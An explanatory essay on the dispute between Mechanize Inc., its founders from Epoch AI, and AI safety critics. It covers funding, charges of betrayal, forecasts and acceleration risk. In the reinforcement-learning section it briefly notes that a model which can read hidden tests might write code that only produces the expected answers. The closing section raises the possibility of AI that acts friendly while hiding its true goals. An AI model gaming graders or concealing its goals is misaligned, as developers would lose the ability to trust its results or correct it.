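# The dispute between Mechanize Inc. and its critics in AI safety

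## What is Mechanize, and what do its founders believe?

Mechanize Inc. is a San Francisco software company that builds simulated work tasks and sells them to AI laboratories for training and testing models. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who all came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in artificial intelligence, announced the company on 17 April 2025. Their stated aim was to help automate every job in the economy.

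The announcement set off a dispute with the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, funders and writers who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of them write on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, or on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement. EA tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it has paid for much AI safety work. Some critics argued that Mechanize would bring dangerous AI sooner. Others feared that full automation would strip people of power, or objected that the founders had built their knowledge and standing at a nonprofit funded largely by AI safety money.

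### The announcement of April 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted Mechanize's launch text in *You Better Mechanize*, a long blog post critical of the company. In the launch text, the founders promised "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" that would make full automation possible. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. The founders proposed to simulate everything people do in their jobs, including long tasks with no clear criterion of success, coordination with colleagues, and changes of plan after an interruption. According to the founders, the models of early 2025 could not do such work because they were unreliable, handled long contexts and images poorly, and had trouble carrying out plans with many steps.

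The founders bet that most of the value of AI would come from ordinary labour and not from "geniuses in a data center". That phrase adapts one that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had used for a large population of AI systems more capable than human experts. To show the size of the market, the founders pointed out that workers in the United States earn around $18 trillion a year, and workers worldwide around $60 trillion. These figures are employers' total spending on wages, which is far more than a seller of training tasks could hope to collect. The founders expected full automation to bring "vast abundance" and wanted to reach it "as soon as possible".

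The launch text named seven investors:

- Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, and Daniel Gross, who invests with him
- Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe
- Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history
- Jeff Dean, at that time Google's chief scientist
- Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic
- the investor Marcus Abramovitch

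A few days after the launch, *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), an article in Fortune, quoted Besiroglu as saying that the founders' "immediate focus is indeed on white-collar work". For the moment, they set aside manual jobs, which would need robots as well as software.

### How a reinforcement learning environment works

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the behaviour that scored well more likely. An RL environment is the place where the model acts, together with the scoring. According to Mechanize's job advertisement *Software Engineering Intern*, each of the company's tasks has a prompt, an environment and an automated grader. The engineer comes up with the task, writes the grader and then runs leading models on the task.

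This example and its numbers are invented. An online shop has a bug that makes it reject discount codes on their last valid day.

1. The prompt describes the complaint and asks the model to fix it.
2. The model receives a working copy of the shop's code on an isolated computer, where it can read files, edit them and run programs.
3. When the model declares that it has finished, the grader runs ten tests that the model has never seen. One checks that the shop accepts a code at 23:59 on its last day, another that it refuses the code a minute later, and several that the rest of the shop still works.
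4. The grader gives a reward of 1 if all ten tests pass and 0 if any fails.
5. The model tries the same task eight times, and two attempts succeed. The average reward is therefore 0.25. In one common training method, each attempt counts by its distance from that average: +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the steps taken in the successful attempts become more probable and those in the failed attempts less so.
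6. The laboratory repeats this over thousands of tasks.

Such tasks take skill to build because of the arithmetic in step 5. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing. A useful task is therefore one that current models solve only some of the time. The tests have to stay hidden because a model that could read them might write code that only produces the expected answers. They also have to be thorough, because a solution with a mistake they miss earns the same reward as a correct one, and training then reinforces the mistake.

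This method suits software because a computer can check much of the work. Many of the activities in the launch text are harder to score. For example, no simple test can show whether an employee set the right priorities after an interruption. The founders' plan depends on someone finding good graders for such work.

### Epoch AI and the founders' departure

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. The institute publishes data on how much computing power, money and hardware developers put into their models. It also runs benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and forecasts AI's progress and economic effects. Forecasters with very different outlooks use its data. Epoch's main funder has been Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

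Erdil and Barnett were researchers at Epoch. Barnett had previously been a data scientist at the forecasting platform Metaculus and a script writer for Rational Animations, which makes educational videos, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. He had already left Epoch when the three announced their company. Besiroglu and Erdil still worked there, and Erdil wrote on X that they would stay "for another month or so", which would mean they left around May 2025. Their move from Epoch to Mechanize angered many people in the AI safety community who had thought of Epoch as an ally.

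### What the founders expect from AI

Besiroglu and Erdil set out their forecasts in an interview of about three hours with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published in the same month as the launch. In the episode notes, Patel disclosed that he was one of their investors and summed up their position as "2045+ timelines", no intelligence explosion, and an economy that nevertheless doubles every year or two. He added that they regard the whole framing of "alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the goals that their developers intend, as mistaken.

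The date is when the founders expected an AI that could replace any remote worker in everything that worker does. Mowshowitz reports their range as 2040 to 2045, but the first chapter of the episode is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would mean about 2055. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a person can.) By either estimate, the founders expected to wait at least fifteen years.

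Part of the founders' reasoning concerns computing power. Over the previous ten years, developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by about ten orders of magnitude, or ten-billion-fold, and a major new ability had appeared about every three years. The founders thought that perhaps three more orders of magnitude were possible before growth had to slow. On those figures, each major advance had come with about three orders of magnitude of growth, so there would be about one more at the old pace, and later ones would take much longer. The argument depends on hardware setting the pace. Mowshowitz replied that developers were also getting more out of the same hardware through better algorithms, and were finding new training methods.

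The founders also think of a job as a bundle of many different tasks. They expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but didn't think this would matter much to travel agents, who spend most of their time on other things. They thought abilities that animals evolved long ago, such as perception, movement and pursuing a goal in unfamiliar surroundings, were harder to reproduce than mathematics or coding. But they expected AI to learn to act independently over longer periods within three to five years, and thought the solution would look fairly simple in hindsight.

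For the same reasons, the founders doubt that there will be a software singularity, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without much more hardware. In the interview, they attributed past progress in AI mostly to scaling. They argued that research requires many skills that AI lacked, above all the judgement to choose which problem to work on.

How can someone reject that loop and still expect the economy to double every year or two? The world economy has been growing by about 3 percent a year, at which rate it doubles in some 23 years. The simplest textbook model of growth makes the link. It gives output as

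Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is about one third. If the number of workers stays fixed, doubling K raises output by only about 26 percent, because there is nobody to operate the additional machines. Full automation removes that limit. Owners can then build workers as they build machines, K and L grow together, and doubling both doubles output even if technology stands still.

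The speed of growth depends on how much the new stock of machines and AI workers produces. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year the stock produces output equal to its own value, owners reinvest half of that output, and a tenth of the stock wears out. The stock then grows by 40 percent a year, and the economy doubles in about two years. The world's capital today is worth several years of output, so the forecast depends on AI labour being very cheap for what it produces, but not on AI being smarter than all humans or redesigning itself.

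The founders later went beyond forecasting in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), where they argue that full automation will come whatever anyone decides and that people should welcome and hasten it. The first claim is a form of technological determinism, the view that physics and incentives, rather than human choice, determine which technologies appear and in what order.

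### The business, and where it stood in late 2026

Mechanize has narrowed its work since the launch text. It later said on its website that it "builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI labs", without naming the labs. It did not train models itself and planned no consumer products. The tasks in these environments included building a feature, reorganising code and finding a fault in an application. Mechanize aimed to automate software engineering first, and its long-term goal was still to automate all valuable work. The site no longer listed Jeff Dean as an investor.

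Other companies sell similar products. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Deeptune had raised $43 million for what it calls "training gyms", in which AI agents practise the daily routines of accountants, customer support staff and software operations engineers. Mechanize raised less, $9.1 million, but at a high valuation of $500 million. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* dates the round to 24 April 2026. If the valuation includes the new money, as Distill Intelligence reports, the investors received less than 2 percent of the company.

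In August 2026 Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 employees and license its technology. The licence would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could still sell to others. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) cites a Business Insider story in which four people familiar with the talks put the deal's value at more than $1.5 billion, three times Mechanize's April valuation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), Google wanted better coding models because customers generally rated its coding agents below those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

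Google completed the deal by 12 September 2026. The Chinese portal Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which again draws on Business Insider, cites Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile, which lists him at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, since August. More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved with him. They work mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's first training on large amounts of text and its final tuning. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the negotiations, and the final price is not clear.

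Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Assadi. Sina reports that the company has lost its founding team, but gives a new post only for Besiroglu, so it is less certain where Barnett and Erdil went. Besiroglu now works at a laboratory that develops leading models, after previously selling to such laboratories.

### The public exchanges, by date

- **17 April 2025:** Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announce Mechanize. Critics reply on X over the following days, among them Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI and who posts an update after talking with Besiroglu. Discussions follow on the EA Forum and LessWrong.
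- **April 2025:** Patel publishes his interview with Besiroglu and Erdil.
- **April 2025:** Mowshowitz responds to both the announcement and the interview in *You Better Mechanize*.
- **23 April 2025:** Fortune publishes Dyos's article on the reaction to the launch.
- **6 October 2025:** Barnett and colleagues publish *The future of AI is already written* on the company's website.

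## Did the founders break faith with the AI safety community?

Other startups have promised to replace workers. Dyos names Mercor, Artisan and CoverzAI, which set out to automate particular departments or tasks, and notes that economists have warned of mass unemployment. Mechanize also faced a more personal objection because its founders had worked at Epoch, which had been funded largely by money meant to reduce the dangers of AI. "Sometimes things happen, but three people at the same org...", wrote Chris Leong on the EA Forum. Epoch also shared the launch announcement on X and wished the founders well, which the person who started the EA Forum discussion read as tacit approval.

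Epoch had already strained its supporters' trust three months earlier, over its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. In January 2025, a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of the o3 model in December 2024. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25 percent on the benchmark, while earlier leading models had scored under 2 percent. OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and only a verbal agreement kept it from training on them. Besiroglu, replying for Epoch, called the secrecy a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

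Besides the secrecy, critics objected that access to the problems could help OpenAI improve its models. A developer can test many small trial models on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score, even if it never trains on the answers. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. But some commenters on LessWrong already spoke of a betrayal of trust, because contributors had thought they were helping to detect dangerous progress. In the same discussion, an Epoch employee said that a planned benchmark for computer use would probably stay private, but would not promise it. Three months later, Besiroglu announced a company that would build computer-use tasks for AI training.

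### The charge of betrayal

Holly Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Dyos reports that she answered Besiroglu's announcement on X with "You are a traitor". Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that a prominent EA had also called him a sellout and a traitor. Other forum members took him to mean Elmore, and several thought she had gone too far.

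Michael Dickens, another forum member, argued that Barnett had accepted AI safety money and was now allegedly using the results to do the opposite of what the funders wanted. Dickens at first described the funders as people who want to slow AI down, but corrected this after Leong pointed out that the funders wanted to understand trends in AI without accidentally advancing it.

Barnett replied that he had never redirected money given to slow AI, and that Mechanize had its own investors. He added that the company did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. Leong found the word "meaningfully" too vague to count as a denial. Barnett asked for evidence that he had acted improperly, and nobody in the exchange produced any.

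Dickens then narrowed his charge. He still thought that what Barnett had learned about AI trends must have helped him decide to start a company, but he put more of the blame on Epoch's founders for either misrepresenting themselves or hiring badly. He thought Besiroglu had behaved badly, but he was unsure about Barnett. Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so any funder could have known his opinion. Besiroglu, by contrast, had been Epoch's associate director from the start and had more influence over how it presented itself.

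Barnett also called it absurd that past donors could bind him indefinitely. One commenter answered that a time-limited obligation is normal, since people often expect someone who has accepted substantial support from one side not to go straight to the other. The commenter would still "probably acquit" Barnett, but didn't want others to treat that as a general rule.

Richard Ngo's objection does not depend on a broken promise. In posts that Mowshowitz reprinted, Ngo argued that people in AI safety are very good at finding the levers of power over AI, such as tests for its most worrying abilities, and that someone then grabs those levers "as soon as possible". He wrote that it is usually somebody else, but that here the people who built the tests did it themselves. A laboratory can use such a test to find out what its model cannot yet do, and then work to raise the score. In December 2024,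 Ngo had already warned that publishing tests of AI's ability to do AI research looks much like trying to speed up that research. He concluded that rules are not enough, because the most valuable action and the most harmful one can be close to each other, and that people should handle key levers only in proportion to how sound their motives are.

FrontierMath is a fair example of what Ngo described. But his argument applies to everyone who builds good tests, including people whose loyalty nobody questions, so it is better evidence about the risks of the field than about the character of the three founders.

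The day after the launch, Jeroen W wrote on the EA Forum that he feared a repeat of Anthropic, whose founders also had EA connections and which, in his view, had ended up making AI more capable. He asked the three founders of Mechanize to explain in detail why they thought their plan was beneficial and low in risk, proposed an open debate on the forum, and urged others not to attack them personally. An Anthropic employee rejected the comparison, saying that Anthropic's founders had set out to make AI go well, while Mechanize made hardly any claim to altruism. Another commenter doubted that a debate would change anything, since Mechanize's founders had explained their disagreements at length for years.

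### Were the three ever part of the community?

Ngo posted an update after talking with Besiroglu, who denied that the founders had belonged to the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with the three over several years, supported Besiroglu's account. He wrote that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI or especially concerned with safety. He did not feel betrayed, because he had regarded them as allies only for a particular purpose, and that alliance was now over.

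Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought they had clearly communicated safety priorities online, and quoted a statement from three months earlier: "I personally take AI risks seriously". But Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote that statement, and he did not join Mechanize. The quotation helps explain why people took Epoch for an ally, but it is weak evidence of what Besiroglu, Erdil or Barnett had led anyone to believe.

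Ngo concluded that the founders had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to still hold, though they were a less central example of what he was criticizing than he had thought.

There is good evidence for the benefits. Epoch introduced itself on the EA Forum with *Announcing Epoch*, and one participant in the discussion argued that its best guesses about the growth of AI systems would help people in AI safety. Epoch also used the forum to raise money in early 2023 and to recruit staff as late as December 2024. The founders' opinions were just as easy to find. One forum member who listened to a long recorded debate between Barnett and Erdil thought that by the end they were close to laughing at the traditional arguments for AI risk. Barnett still calls himself an effective altruist, saying that he shares the movement's principles and disagrees only about whether to speed AI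 up.

The three founders therefore took part in the community's debates and gained from its money and attention without sharing its central belief. Whether that made them members depends on the definition, but the charge of betrayal depends more on whether they misled anyone about their views. The public record suggests that Barnett, at least, did not.

### The money

Ben Landau-Taylor joked on X that if startups keep eating the AI safety nonprofits, and Open Philanthropy keeps supplying new ones, then it is really feeding the startups. A commenter under Leong's post said Epoch had received $9 million from Open Philanthropy. That figure comes from three grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022), a first grant of $1,960,000 and two later ones of $188,558 and $6,922,565, for a total of $9.07 million.

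The commenter's figure was out of date by April 2025 because it omits a $4,132,488 grant. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, a record from the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, dates the grant to February 2025, while Epoch AI's *Our Funding* dates it to April 2024. Both dates are before Mechanize. The table follows Epoch's list, with running totals added.

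| Date of grant | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | $1,960,000 |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | $2,148,558 |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | $9,071,123 |
| April 2024 (February 2025 in the funder's record) | $4,132,488 | $13,203,611 |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | $13,273,611 |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | $21,773,611 |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | $24,513,611 |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | $25,113,611 |
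| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | $47,845,707 |

Open Philanthropy made its early grants to Epoch under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI. The grants had the narrower stated purpose of studying the pace of progress and helping to forecast advanced AI and its economic effects, and Epoch did that work. The published grant descriptions do not require staff to hold any particular view or restrict what they do afterwards, although several commenters admitted that they did not know what Epoch and its donors had discussed privately.

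Commenters discussed whether donors have a claim if an organisation changes its mind after they have paid. One pointed out that in February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, so in 2025 it could have been spending donations made on the strength of older views. He compared this with a progressive campaign group that moves to the moderate left, which he said should not use progressives' donations to promote its new position. He conceded that any shift at Epoch was smaller, and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Someone else asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to EA, would then owe refunds for its own turn towards AI, and nobody offered a rule that would settle both cases.

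After the founders published their essay on technological determinism, a LessWrong commenter wrote that they were "basically taking openphil money to develop a startup idea". Another commenter asked for a source and called the statement very misleading because it suggested that Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund Mechanize. The first commenter agreed that it had not knowingly done so and promised to edit his comment. He still thought it very likely that Epoch salaries had supported early work on the company, but he had found no evidence that the founders were building anything like its product while at Epoch, only that they had researched the economics of automation there. Besiroglu and Erdil's last weeks at Epoch did overlap with their new company, which is a possible conflict of interest but much less serious than a grant to a startup.

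### Jaime Sevilla's position

The dispute also drew in Sevilla, who co-founded Epoch and stayed as its director. A commenter mistook him for one of the people leaving, and corrected this when Sevilla replied. Sevilla wrote that he could have joined a major AI laboratory but thought his work at Epoch did more good.

On balance, he favoured faster development of AI so that people could enjoy the benefits sooner. He was worried about concentration of power and about gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people, but not very worried about a violent takeover by AI. He stressed that these were his own opinions and that his colleagues held a variety of others. He had started Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had since grown more sceptical of the risks. Epoch AI now describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether progress in AI is good, and acknowledges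 that many of its projects may advance the technology. That text dates from 2026, so it is not evidence of what donors understood in 2022 or 2023.

Sevilla drew the most criticism for a remark about his family. He wrote that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his relatives benefiting from AI, and that for some of his older relatives it might matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. He also wrote that he would not personally accept a hypothetical 100-year delay that cut the risk of AI turning out badly for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it cut the risk a hundredfold, to 0.15 percent. He did not think the world faced such a choice, and said it was not his to make alone.

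Critics replied that impartiality is a core value of effective altruism (EA), and that someone in Sevilla's position should be as impartial as a politician, who must not give his own mother more weight than any other constituent. His defenders answered that few EAs claim to care about strangers as much as about their families, and that Epoch could not bring forward AI's benefits for his relatives alone. They saw him as weighing people alive today against people who will live later, a trade-off on which EAs commonly disagree. This defence answers the charge of favouritism fairly well, but not one critic's worry that love for elderly relatives could lead someone to accept too much risk on behalf of the young.

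### Trust and hiring at forecasting groups

Leong focused more on the damage to others than on the founders' guilt. Forecasting groups need staff with varied views, because like-minded people will share the same biases. They also need outsiders to speak to them freely. Hiring such staff and speaking openly to these groups both become risky, he argued, if staff who worry less about AI take what they learn and "cash in on the AI boom". He called the founders' exit a "massive burning of the commons", meaning that three people had used up trust that many others relied on. He also expected Epoch to have more trouble raising money.

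That last prediction has not come true. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026, nearly as much as all its earlier grants to Epoch combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI safety work, made two grants to Epoch in 2026. The damage to trust that Leong feared is harder to observe, because grant records do not show whether people have stopped discussing some things with forecasters.

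Some commenters proposed a professional norm, like those that stop doctors and lawyers from exploiting what clients tell them. One critic objected that a general rule against using knowledge against the wishes of whoever provided it would also bind people who left OpenAI over safety concerns and then criticised the company. Leong admitted that he had no finished rule to offer. When the same critic asked what the founders had misused, Leong answered that they were "recklessly accelerating AI". The critic replied that acceleration was then the real complaint and trust was secondary. This is a strong reply, since Leong would hardly have objected if the founders had used the same knowledge to start a safety company.

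Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that even someone who shared the founders' views should give some weight to cooperating with people who disagree, and could probably find something more useful to do. Another commenter on the forum saw no failure of cooperation. He said Epoch's funders and the founders had made a mutually beneficial trade, though their values only partly overlapped, and he wanted EA to remain able to make such trades.

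An Epoch employee warned that Leong's attitude would create an intellectual bubble. Leong replied that he was talking about whom to fund and hire, and that people should listen to good forecasters whatever their opinions. Yarrow Bouchard, another forum member, thought Leong's aims were incompatible. Bouchard argued that Epoch could either accept that some of its staff would see an automation startup as good for the world, or hire only people who expected AGI soon and thought it very dangerous, in which case its forecasts would repeat the beliefs it had hired for.

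David Mathers answered that Bouchard had left out several kinds of people. Some expect AGI to take a long time but still think it very dangerous. Others have no firm view on when it will come but think the risk is high whenever it does. Mathers himself put the risk of extinction low, though at no less than about 1 in 1,000, which he still thought bad enough to matter. A group could hire all of these people and still have real disagreement about dates and probabilities. Mathers granted that the tension was real but said that people worried about AI have often seen projects framed as reducing risk end up making AI more capable, and may reasonably weigh that danger against the danger of an echo chamber. His answer works better for forecasts of when AGI will arrive than for forecasts of how dangerous it will be, because the people such a policy would screen out are mostly those who think the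 danger small enough to justify going faster.

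## Does Mechanize's work make an AI catastrophe more likely?

The most serious charge against Mechanize is that its work speeds the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain, and that an earlier arrival is more dangerous. The charge fails if Mechanize's training tasks barely affect the date or if an earlier date adds no danger.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In posts on X that Mowshowitz collected, Aguirre wrote that automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people and would contribute directly to runaway growth of machine intelligence. He called the two "inextricably linked" and saw Mechanize as another entrant in the race to AGI under a slightly different name. Adam Scholl called full automation one of the most harmful aims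 anyone could pursue. He asked the founders whether they were unworried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects) or expected faster progress to help.

### Is job automation specialised AI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, partly defended the company. He thinks general superintelligence is likely to be very dangerous and wants a stronger push for specialised AI instead, so a company that automates particular jobs seemed to him a step in the right direction.

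Others answered that nothing in the launch text was specialised. A commenter called Siebe pointed out that it described general AI that acts on its own over long periods. Ngo called this "one of the *least* specialized AI products I've ever heard a company pitch". He argued that if long tasks with no clear criterion of success count as narrow, so do the most direct paths to superintelligence. He expected autonomy, which Mechanize was working on, to be the last part of AGI to arrive.

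Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that Mechanize's product would give laboratories more to gain from racing, because it would complement raw reasoning ability rather than replace it. Once a model that reasons well can also keep track of a week-long project, both the model and any further improvement in its reasoning become more valuable. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought it plausible that varied training data would also make models more intelligent in general.

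The critics have the stronger argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh's defence would work for a company that sold invoice-reading software, but Mechanize sells to laboratories that put whatever their models learn into general-purpose systems. Reinforcement learning has also raised general ability before. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

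### Can one startup matter?

Aguirre himself noted that many of the world's biggest companies were already trying to automate labour. Mowshowitz wrote that he no longer worried about more money going into AI development, and cared instead about which abilities a company works on. Other startups also sell training environments, so laboratories would have had some without Mechanize.

Google was willing to discuss a deal of more than $1.5 billion, which suggests that it expected Mechanize's staff and technology to improve its models noticeably. But a laboratory will pay a lot to catch up with its rivals even if the field as a whole hardly moves faster. Mechanize therefore probably has little effect on when superintelligence arrives. A small effect reduces the benefits of the founders' work by the same factor as the harms, so it defends them less than it might seem to. Someone who thinks faster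 AI is bad will still think the company does a little harm, and the founders can't claim much credit for hastening abundance.

### The move to software engineering

When Mechanize chose to automate software engineering first, Leong wrote on the EA Forum that the company was being "even more irresponsible than we previously thought". AI laboratories rely on software engineering, so AI that can do this work may help them build better AI faster.

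Barnett replied that a software singularity was unlikely, and that without one he expected no extraordinary gains from automating software engineering. In his view, software engineering was simply a large and growing share of employers' spending on white-collar work.

Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research at a laboratory, and that each doubling of software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, twice as many researchers finish it in three quarters of the time. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 9, the one after that under 7, and later ones would keep getting shorter. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, the first three would take 12, 18 and 27 months,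 and progress would slow down.

Besiroglu expects the loop to be weak. In the podcast interview, he argued that research has diminishing returns and needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need a lot of hardware in one place. Mowshowitz disagreed about the likely numbers but accepted that this was an empirical question.

Besiroglu also conceded that the chance of a software singularity would be quite high if AGI arrived by 2027. AGI that early would have come without an enormous increase in hardware, which would mean that better software can do much of what he attributes to computing power. His doubts about the loop therefore depend largely on his long timelines.

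Mowshowitz's verdict also depended on how far off superintelligence is. If it is as far off as the founders believe, he wrote, practical automation would mostly make life better sooner, and speeding it up could make sense. If it is near, the same work leaves less time to prepare and makes a good outcome less likely. A company could then justify its work only by advancing useful everyday tasks while taking great care to avoid advancing dangerous abilities, and Mechanize has not tried to do this.

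### The forecasts against the evidence of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model measured at that point had a horizon of about five hours. By March a newer model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, though the estimate was very rough, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

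In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In April 2025, Mechanize's founders had expected AI to take three to five years to learn to act independently over longer periods, but for software, much of that progress happened in a year and a half.

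Their doubts about AI's judgement have held up better. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and the other 2 percent.

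Test results may also overstate the models' abilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with the lengths of tasks that AI completes in actual work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The most direct evidence about a software singularity comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.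 However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned whether AI agents were the reason Anthropic's models started to improve faster in late 2025. OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, improving about twice as fast after the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credits agents with that earlier change, because they were not good enough in 2024. Nostalgebraist therefore asked whether Anthropic was simply getting the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also linked faster progress to reasoning models, and warned that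 the speedup might not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

If nostalgebraist is right, Barnett's view of the software singularity looks stronger. Mechanize seems harder to defend, though, because the increase in speed would have come from reinforcement learning, which is what the company's products are for.

There is a similar disagreement about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data on how badly 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of the company's code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thought that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was probably catching up by applying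 two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within months. If so, the fast decline would not last.

The evidence from 2026 counts against the founders' long timelines and, more weakly, against their doubts about a software singularity. Models still choose research problems badly, but they may be able to speed up research significantly without choosing them well. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the founders a year earlier, when they listed the skills that AI still lacked.

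### Barnett's case for speed

Barnett would defend his work even if a software singularity were likely. In his reply to Leong, he argued that faster AI progress gives people living now better medicine, better technology and more wealth sooner, and that no foreseeable lasting harm is big enough to outweigh these benefits. In the podcast interview, Besiroglu and Erdil were unsure whether faster progress made a good outcome more or less likely. They suggested giving more weight to people who exist now, because many will die during any delay and nobody can reliably steer the distant future.

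If advanced AI prevented every death, getting it a year earlier would save about 60 million lives, the number of people who die each year. That is about 0.7% of the world's population of a little over 8 billion, so adding 0.7 percentage points to the risk of extinction would cause about as many deaths on average. Counting only deaths among people alive today, speeding AI up by a year is therefore worth it only if it adds less risk than that. The limit is lower if AI prevents only some deaths, and far lower for anyone who also counts future generations. It is somewhat higher for someone who adds gains in health and income.

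One critic on the forum compared Barnett's position to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller" and asked why he did not wait until progress had stalled. The critic conceded that, if AGI were far enough away, there might be a case for hurrying to reach it before biotechnology caused a catastrophe. That argument holds only if AI is less dangerous than biotechnology, while Barnett's depends on the added risk from AI being very small.

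### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the founders' fullest argument that the risk is small. It criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the founders chose because they considered it the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AI with preferences very unlike human ones, and that such AI, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

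The founders mainly object that this theory makes no predictions anyone can test before superintelligence exists. They say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to act friendly will act friendly whatever its goals. The founders answer that a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

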